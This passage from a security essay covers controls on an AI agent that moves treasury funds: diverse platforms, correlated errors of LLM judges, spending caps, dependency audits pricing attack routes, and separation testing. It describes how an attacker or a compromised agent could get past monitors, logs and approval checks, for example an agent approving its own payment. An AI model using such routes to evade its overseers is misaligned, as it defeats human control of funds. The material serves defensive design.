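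A building where the attacker can touch the machine is a hard environment for a protected signer. A company might run one signer on an Intel processor and another on an AMD processor so that a flaw in one maker's design can't expose both keys. This would have worked against the software attack on AMD's Milan processors. It would have helped much less against the Battering RAM attack, which affected both makers' products because they had independently chosen to encrypt memory in the same predictable way. But the attacker would still have needed physical access to both machines, so keeping them in separate buildings would have helped more than buying them from separate makers.

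Running different operating systems protects against flaws in code that only one of them contains. Versions of Linux from different suppliers can have different names but run much the same kernel. Public vulnerability databases list the products each flaw affects, so a company can count how many past flaws affected both systems it is considering.

Suppose two systems each had 100 serious flaws over five years, and five of those flaws were shared. If a company runs one signer on each system and requires both to sign, the 95 unshared flaws in each system can no longer cause a failure on their own. An attacker could still use any of the five shared flaws against both signers. The attacker could also combine a different flaw from each system, although that takes more work.

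Such a count leaves out flaws that nobody has reported. It also has the weakness that Knight and Leveson found in the UCLA study, because systems with different flaws can fail under the same attack. Changing the operating system also doesn't fix flaws in the software that runs on it. The mistakes in threshold-signing code, for example, would have exposed a key on any platform.

### Language models that judge an agent's requests

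Some policy layers use a second language model to check whether a request matches what the user wanted, as the fourth layer of Sambrook and Sovio's keystore system does. A company might expect a model from another provider to catch the agent's mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. When two models on Helm both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42%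 and about 13%.

Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, but models from different companies shared errors too. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which models came from the same company. The researchers then used one model as a judge, grading the others against its own answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In the treasury, a judge that misreads an invoice in the same way as the agent would approve the resulting payment.

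These figures apply to cases where both models are wrong. A yes-or-no decision about a payment has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong at once. Two studies from 2026 measured this more directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer to each question. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

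Kohli expresses this as an effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many judges of this kind a company added, the figure would never exceed about 2.6.

The questions were often ambiguous, and each model disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of them. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on an easier task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a second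 dataset, about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

Neither study tested judges of payments, but the correlations can illustrate what a second judge might add. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 8% of bad requests. Independent errors would let 0.64% past both. With a correlation of 0.56, the rate is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048.

The second judge lowers the failure rate from 8% to 4.8%.

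A weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one as the second judge. Hossain and colleagues found that small models with published weights were wrong about 34% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of the leading models was only about 0.07. If the company paired one of these small models with its judge that misses 8% of bad requests, about 3.6% of bad requests would pass both. But the small model would also refuse about a third of legitimate payments, so the company would need people to review its refusals.

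The cause of the correlation is uncertain. Kohli found that questions on which people disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among leading models on the 400 pairs barely changed after adjusting for how hard each pair was for the small models. Both findings are consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, whose measure of difficulty depends on which programs are being compared. A question can be easy for people and small models but hard for every leading model, so a company can't find the dangerous requests just by asking its staff which ones look difficult.

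### Fixed rules beside a model judge

A fixed-rule check has different weaknesses from a language model. It compares the day's total with the limit and doesn't use the text of the invoice, so a misunderstanding shared by the agent and a model judge doesn't cause the check to fail. This is probably the closest the treasury comes to Littlewood and Miller's case of methods that are prone to fail on different inputs.

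An attacker can choose requests that satisfy every rule, such as a false invoice from an approved supplier. For such requests, the chance of theft depends on how often the agent and the model judge both fail on the same request.

Different logic also doesn't protect against someone who administers the host on which both checks run, or against false data that the checks share. Suppose the agent, the model judge and the fixed rule all look up payment addresses in one supplier list. If an attacker replaces a supplier's address with their own, all three will approve a payment to the attacker even though each is working correctly. Bybit's employees had the same problem with their shared web page.

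### What diversity costs

Each extra version needs its own developers, tests and updates. Littlewood and colleagues describe one experiment with commercial programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first. They argue that developing two versions may have been cheaper than making a single program equally reliable, because testing one program further brings smaller and smaller improvements.

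Airbus used different programs in the flight controls of the A320 and its successors. Boeing used different processors in the 777's flight controls, but not different programs. Keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. If the treasury's developers work in two isolated teams, the teams may share fewer coding mistakes, but neither can warn the other about a gap in the list of rules.

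Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, the same mistakes may appear in every version. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that code from a single model varies less than the code the model was trained on.

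More suppliers also mean more settings to get wrong and more accounts to protect. Suppose three controls run on the same platform. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats all three, and each control has a 1% chance of a configuration error that exposes it. If the company moves them to three different platforms, the chance of a shared flaw falls to 0.2%. But the staff know each platform less well, so each control's chance of a configuration error rises to 3%.

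| Controls an attacker must defeat | Yearly chance of loss, same platform | Yearly chance of loss, different platforms |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Any two | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Any one | 4.9% | 8.9% |

Diversity helps a great deal if the attacker has to defeat several controls, even though each control has become weaker. If compromising any one of them is enough to empty the account, as when three machines each hold a full copy of the key, using different platforms only gives the attacker more ways in.

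## Preventing joint compromise or limiting its cost

A company can spend money to make its controls less likely to fail together, or to reduce what it loses when they do. The stricter treasury requires three signatures, but one administrator account can produce all of them, so an attacker takes the $10 million in about 1% of years. Suppose the company can afford either separate administrators for each component or a smart account that limits the loss to $100,000.

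### What each purchase saves

Supporters of limits argue that nobody can list every shared cause of failure in advance, and that a limit works whatever made the controls fail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber agencies from five countries, takes a similar view. It advises that, until security practices mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

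Supporters of independence reply that even when a limit caps a theft, the company has to investigate, replace its keys and stop paying suppliers in the meantime. A payment limit also doesn't cap every kind of harm, and would not have protected the organisations whose email hackers read with a key stolen from Microsoft. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends data doesn't change the fact that the agent has already read it, and that a disclosure can't always be reversed.

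Suppose each joint compromise costs the company $500,000 in investigation and lost business, on top of the stolen money. The table gives the average yearly loss. The last column adds an unidentified shared cause that defeats all three controls in 0.2% of years.

| Purchase | No other shared cause | One unidentified shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrators | $700 | $21,700 |
| Cap of $100,000 | $6,000 | $7,200 |
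| Both | $40 | $1,200 |

Separate administrators are the better purchase if the company has already found every shared cause, but the cap is better if unidentified causes lead to joint compromise more than about once in 1,800 years. No single company has enough records to show that the rate is that low, so the cap is the safer first purchase for a treasury like this one.

However, these figures assume that the administrator account can't change the cap. Limiting the loss therefore also requires some independence between parts of the system, and the company still has to decide which parts to separate first.

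### Official guidance on decisions and enforcement

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes networks that check every request anew, because an attacker may already be inside the network. A policy administrator carries out the policy engine's decisions, for example by issuing a temporary credential, and an enforcement point in front of the resource opens or closes the connection. These parts communicate over a control plane, a separate network that ordinary machines can't reach directly.

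NIST recommends moving enforcement close to the resource, because a checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it. In the treasury, a smart account is as close as enforcement can get, since its code releases the money.

This division stops an agent from going around the check, but it doesn't protect against a corrupt decision. The enforcement point follows the policy administrator's commands, and anyone who can edit the engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes. NIST advises companies to log and audit such changes, but logs and audits may reveal a theft only after it has happened. A limit in the smart account's own code adds a second check that the policy engine can't override.

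Every request also stops if the policy engine goes down. NIST suggests running copies in several locations, which helps with outages but not with an administrator who can edit the rules in every copy.

The six agencies want a central decision point to verify each agent's identity and authority for every request. They also want overlapping controls with no single point of failure. A company can satisfy both only if some controls keep working when the central point makes a wrong decision.

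The agencies go further, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require human approval before any high-impact action. An agent that can move $10 million clearly doesn't meet that standard, but one that can pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 a day might, depending on how much the company can afford to lose.

Official advice on agents' keys is less settled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to apply the zero-trust guidelines to agents. They were still asking the public how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions.

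### A dependency audit of the treasury

An audit starts with a list of everything each component relies on. Suppose the company runs the stricter treasury's policy engine and signer in trusted execution environments.

| Dependency | Agent | Policy engine | Signer | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Main account | Main account | Main account | All three |
| Login provider | Company sign-on | Company sign-on | Company sign-on | All three |
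| Build and release pipeline | Company pipeline | Company pipeline | Company pipeline | All three |
| Software packages | Model gateway | Model gateway, payment reader | Payment reader | Two pairs |
| Administrators | Two engineers | Same two | Same two | All three |
| Attestation | None | Chip maker A | Chip maker A | Policy engine and signer |
| Network | Private network | Private network | Private network | All three |
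| Time and price data | One clock, one price feed | Same | Same | All three |
| Backup and recovery keys | Main account's storage | Same | Same | All three |

A list written from memory will miss entries. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes how engineers used discovery tools to check what they had deployed and whether the observed network traffic matched their policies. The company could compare its list with its network traffic, cloud permissions and installed packages in the same way.

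The next step is to determine which of the three signatures an attacker could obtain by controlling each shared entry. An attacker who controls the cloud account could obtain all three, so the account is a cut set with one element. The account's owner can't read keys inside the protected machines, but the account's storage holds backups of all three keys and the password that decrypts them.

The components sign their messages, so an attacker on the network can block payments but can't forge them, and the network therefore isn't a cut set for theft. A false price could make a large payment in ether look smaller than $50,000, but the attacker would also need control of the agent to request the payment and an address on the approved list to receive it.

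The table lists the cut sets with one or two elements. The costs are illustrative and use the earlier figures of $20,000 for the agent, $1 million for the signer and $50,000 for an administrator's login.

| Cut set | Why it is enough | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Either administrator's login | Commands all three components | $50,000 |
| Release pipeline | Installs altered software on all three | $150,000 |
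| Cloud account owner's login | Opens the backups of all three keys | $250,000 |
| Chip maker's attestation key, and the agent | A false machine receives the policy engine's and signer's keys | $320,000 |
| Flaw in the payment reader, and the agent | Defeats the policy engine and the signer | $520,000 |
| Login provider | Can log in as an administrator | $800,000 |
| Poisoned model gateway, and the signer | Takes over the agent and the policy engine | $1.1 million |

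### Removing the cheapest route and repeating

The company removes the cheapest cut set, works out which one is now the cheapest, and repeats.

1. It gives each component its own administrators. The cheapest attack is now through the release pipeline, at $150,000.
2. The signer's administrators build and install their own releases from reviewed source code. The pipeline no longer reaches the signer, and the cheapest attack is through the cloud account, at $250,000.
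3. The company moves the key backups out of the cloud account. The cheapest attack now needs the attestation key and the agent, at $320,000.
4. It moves the signer to another maker's processor. The cheapest attack is now through the payment reader and the agent, at $520,000.

The last step assumes that an attack on one maker's processors doesn't work on the other's, which wasn't true of Battering RAM.

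These four changes raise the cost of the cheapest attack about tenfold. But a thief who spends $520,000 to steal $10 million still makes about $9.5 million. Even if the three components shared nothing, defeating them separately would cost only $1.22 million.

The cap reduces the reward instead. If a thief can take at most $100,000, the first change alone makes the cheapest attack cost more than it yields. This deters only attackers who want money and have to recover the whole cost from one victim. The group that poisoned LiteLLM could spread its costs over every company that installed the library.

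The smart account also adds entries to the list, above all the keys that can change its rules. If the keyholders reach those keys through the company sign-on, the cap also depends on the shared login provider. The company therefore has to repeat the audit whenever it adds a control.

### Fixes that create a new shared dependency

Three groups of administrators are harder to supervise than one. Suppose the company responds by buying a monitoring tool and installing it with full rights on every machine, including those that build software for each component. If an attacker can take over the tool's console for $80,000, they can alter all three components' software. After four rounds of improvements, the cost of the cheapest attack has fallen from $520,000 to $80,000.

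The company can avoid this by having each component send copies of its records to the monitor, which has no login to any of them. The records still need protection, since NIST warns that stored network data and the tool used to write access policies can show an attacker which accounts are worth stealing. The six agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another, so that the others keep working if an attacker disables one.

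Tools that protect passwords can have the same effect. A credential proxy adds the password to an agent's request on its way out, so the agent never sees it. Interviewed in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says this concentrates authority in the proxy, which becomes a confused deputy if it adds the password to whatever the agent sends. He also warns that putting a password vault on the agent's own host only moves the secret.

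An audit can find links between components that a diagram doesn't show, as one published design illustrates. Agentic Wallet's *Security Model Overview* describes an open-source system with separate services for agents, policy and signing. No agent can read a signing key, and the system refuses a payment if it can't reach the policy engine. However, outside requests to all three services enter through one gateway, and an access key with the scope "all" covers wallets, transactions, policies, agents and audit records. A thief with such a key could presumably relax a policy and then request a payment that the policy used to forbid.

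The documentation also puts submitting a transaction and approving one that is waiting for an operator under the same "transactions" scope. Unless the company adds another check, an agent whose key has that scope could apparently approve its own request. Agentic Wallet's *Security Architecture* advises against using the "all" scope and lists three threats the design does not cover: a compromised host, false data from the computers that report the ledger's state, and flaws in the ledger programs the wallet connects to. Exclusions like these are a good place for a company to start its own audit.

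### Testing whether the parts are separate

A company can test separation by giving testers full control of one component and recording what else they reach. For the agent's machine, the testers get the administrator's login and may use any saved password, open session or network connection they find. The company writes down in advance what they should be able to reach from that machine, which is only the address where the policy engine accepts requests. The testers then repeat the exercise from the policy engine, the signer's host, the release pipeline, the cloud account and the monitoring tool.

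Starting inside matters because testers who start outside may spend their whole budget on the first control and never try the second. The exercise also provides an estimate of how often the second control holds once the first has failed, which can't be learned from lists of thefts.

The estimate will be rough, because even if ten separate teams all fail to reach the signer, the true success rate for such teams could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A determined attacker also has more time than a team hired for two weeks. A successful attempt is more informative because it identifies a particular link that the company can remove.

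The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend exercises in which testers act as attackers, and OpenAI recommends response drills before an agent gets broad autonomy. Neither guide reports results from a separation test like this one. The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

The company should also rehearse its response to a break-in by treating the main cloud account and the company sign-on as lost. Staff then freeze the smart account, revoke the signer's key, start a new signer elsewhere, register its key and pay one supplier. They record how long each step takes and which steps need the lost account, for example because the emergency telephone numbers are stored there.

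The time a company takes to freeze a compromised account affects how much it loses. If the account pays out at most $50,000 in any 24 hours, freezing it within a day limits the theft to $50,000. If a rehearsal of the freeze takes 30 hours, the company should expect to lose $100,000.

A rehearsal may also show that registering a new signer counts as a rule change, so suppliers have to wait another 48 hours. The company could register a spare key in advance, but would then have to protect that key as well.

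### Why stopping, logging and recovery need their own root of trust

An attacker who controls the cloud account can use it to disable anything that would expose or interrupt the theft. The stop mechanism, the logs and the recovery keys therefore have to work without that account, its administrators or the company sign-on.

The stop mechanism is the easiest part to separate, because a key that can only freeze the account can't be used to steal from it. The company can give separate freeze keys to the finance director, the security team and an outside firm, and let any of them freeze the account alone. Unfreezing it should require several people. A thief with a freeze key could stop payments, so the company also needs a way to replace a stolen key quickly.

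The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ways to interrupt or halt agents among possible safeguards, but halting the agent isn't enough by itself. OpenAI warns that ending a task might not cancel a credential already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. In the treasury, someone could still submit a payment that the signer approved before the agent stopped, unless the account is frozen.

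Logs need protection from the components whose activity they record. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments by compromising a minor tool the agent uses. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work. The agencies advise companies to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

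Even a protected log contains false entries if a compromised component sends them. The treasury's monitor should therefore compare the log with payments on the ledger, which the company's administrators can't edit. It should read the ledger through a different supplier from the one the signer uses.

A company that fingerprints its log entries still needs a copy of the original fingerprints somewhere an attacker can't reach. Agentic Wallet calculates a fingerprint from each request, the policy decision and the simulation result, and anyone with the stored data can recalculate it. An attacker who can edit both the data and the fingerprint can therefore make them match again, and the company can detect the change only by checking against the outside copy.

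An attacker who compromises the cloud account can use any recovery keys stored there to take over the treasury, or delete them and lock the company out. The company could instead divide a recovery key among the finance director, a law firm and a bank vault, and require two of the three shares to use it. The 48-hour delay should also apply to recovery, so that the security team can cancel an attempt by someone who has stolen two shares.

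### The four arrangements compared

The table compares split signing, a protected machine, an account limit and human approval, each used alone except where approval needs a limit to trigger it. The first five rows show the most an attacker could take by controlling only the item on the left. Under split signing, the policy service must always sign and is in a different cloud from the agent. In the last two columns, the smart account enforces a $50,000 daily limit and delays rule changes by 48 hours. The people who can change the rules or cancel a change don't depend on the main cloud account.

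| | Split signing | Policy and key in a protected machine | Limit in the account | Approval on a separate device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's host** | $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day, plus wrongly approved requests |
| **Cloud administrator** | $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day, unless the hardware has a flaw | $50,000 a day | $50,000 a day, plus wrongly approved requests |
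| **Release pipeline** | $10 million if enough parties install its software | $10 million unless reviewers catch the altered release | $50,000 a day if someone cancels malicious rule changes | $50,000 a day; $10 million if it also builds the approval app |
| **Chip maker's attestation key** | Nothing, unless a quorum of shares relies on it | $10 million if a false machine obtains the key | $50,000 a day if the signer relies on it | $50,000 a day if the signer relies on it |
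| **Approver's device** | Nothing | Nothing, unless its owner can override the policy alone | Nothing, unless it can change the rules | Nothing alone; $10 million with the agent |
| **Delay** | Brief | Brief | None within the limit; 48 hours for rule changes | None within the limit; minutes or hours above it |
| **Availability, if each part works 99% of the time** | 99% | 99% | 98% with a separate policy engine and signer | 98% within the limit; above it, only while the approver is reachable |
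| **Staffing** | Operators at two organisations | Release reviewers and holders of key shares | Code auditors and someone on watch at all hours | An approver and a deputy |

The account limit is the only arrangement that holds the loss to $50,000 a day in all five cases, but someone must watch for malicious rule changes around the clock. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes just over five full-time employees, each working about 1,700 hours. A small company could instead hire an outside firm and give it keys that can only freeze the account or cancel a pending change. An attacker who compromised that firm could stop payments or suppress an alarm, but couldn't take the money without defeating another control.

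The other arrangements matter more when a low cap would stop the agent from doing its job. An agent that trades the whole treasury several times a day can't work under a $50,000 limit, and a finance director can't approve trades that the agent has to make within seconds. The company then has to rely mainly on keeping the controls independent, and can limit the loss only by giving the agent a smaller treasury.
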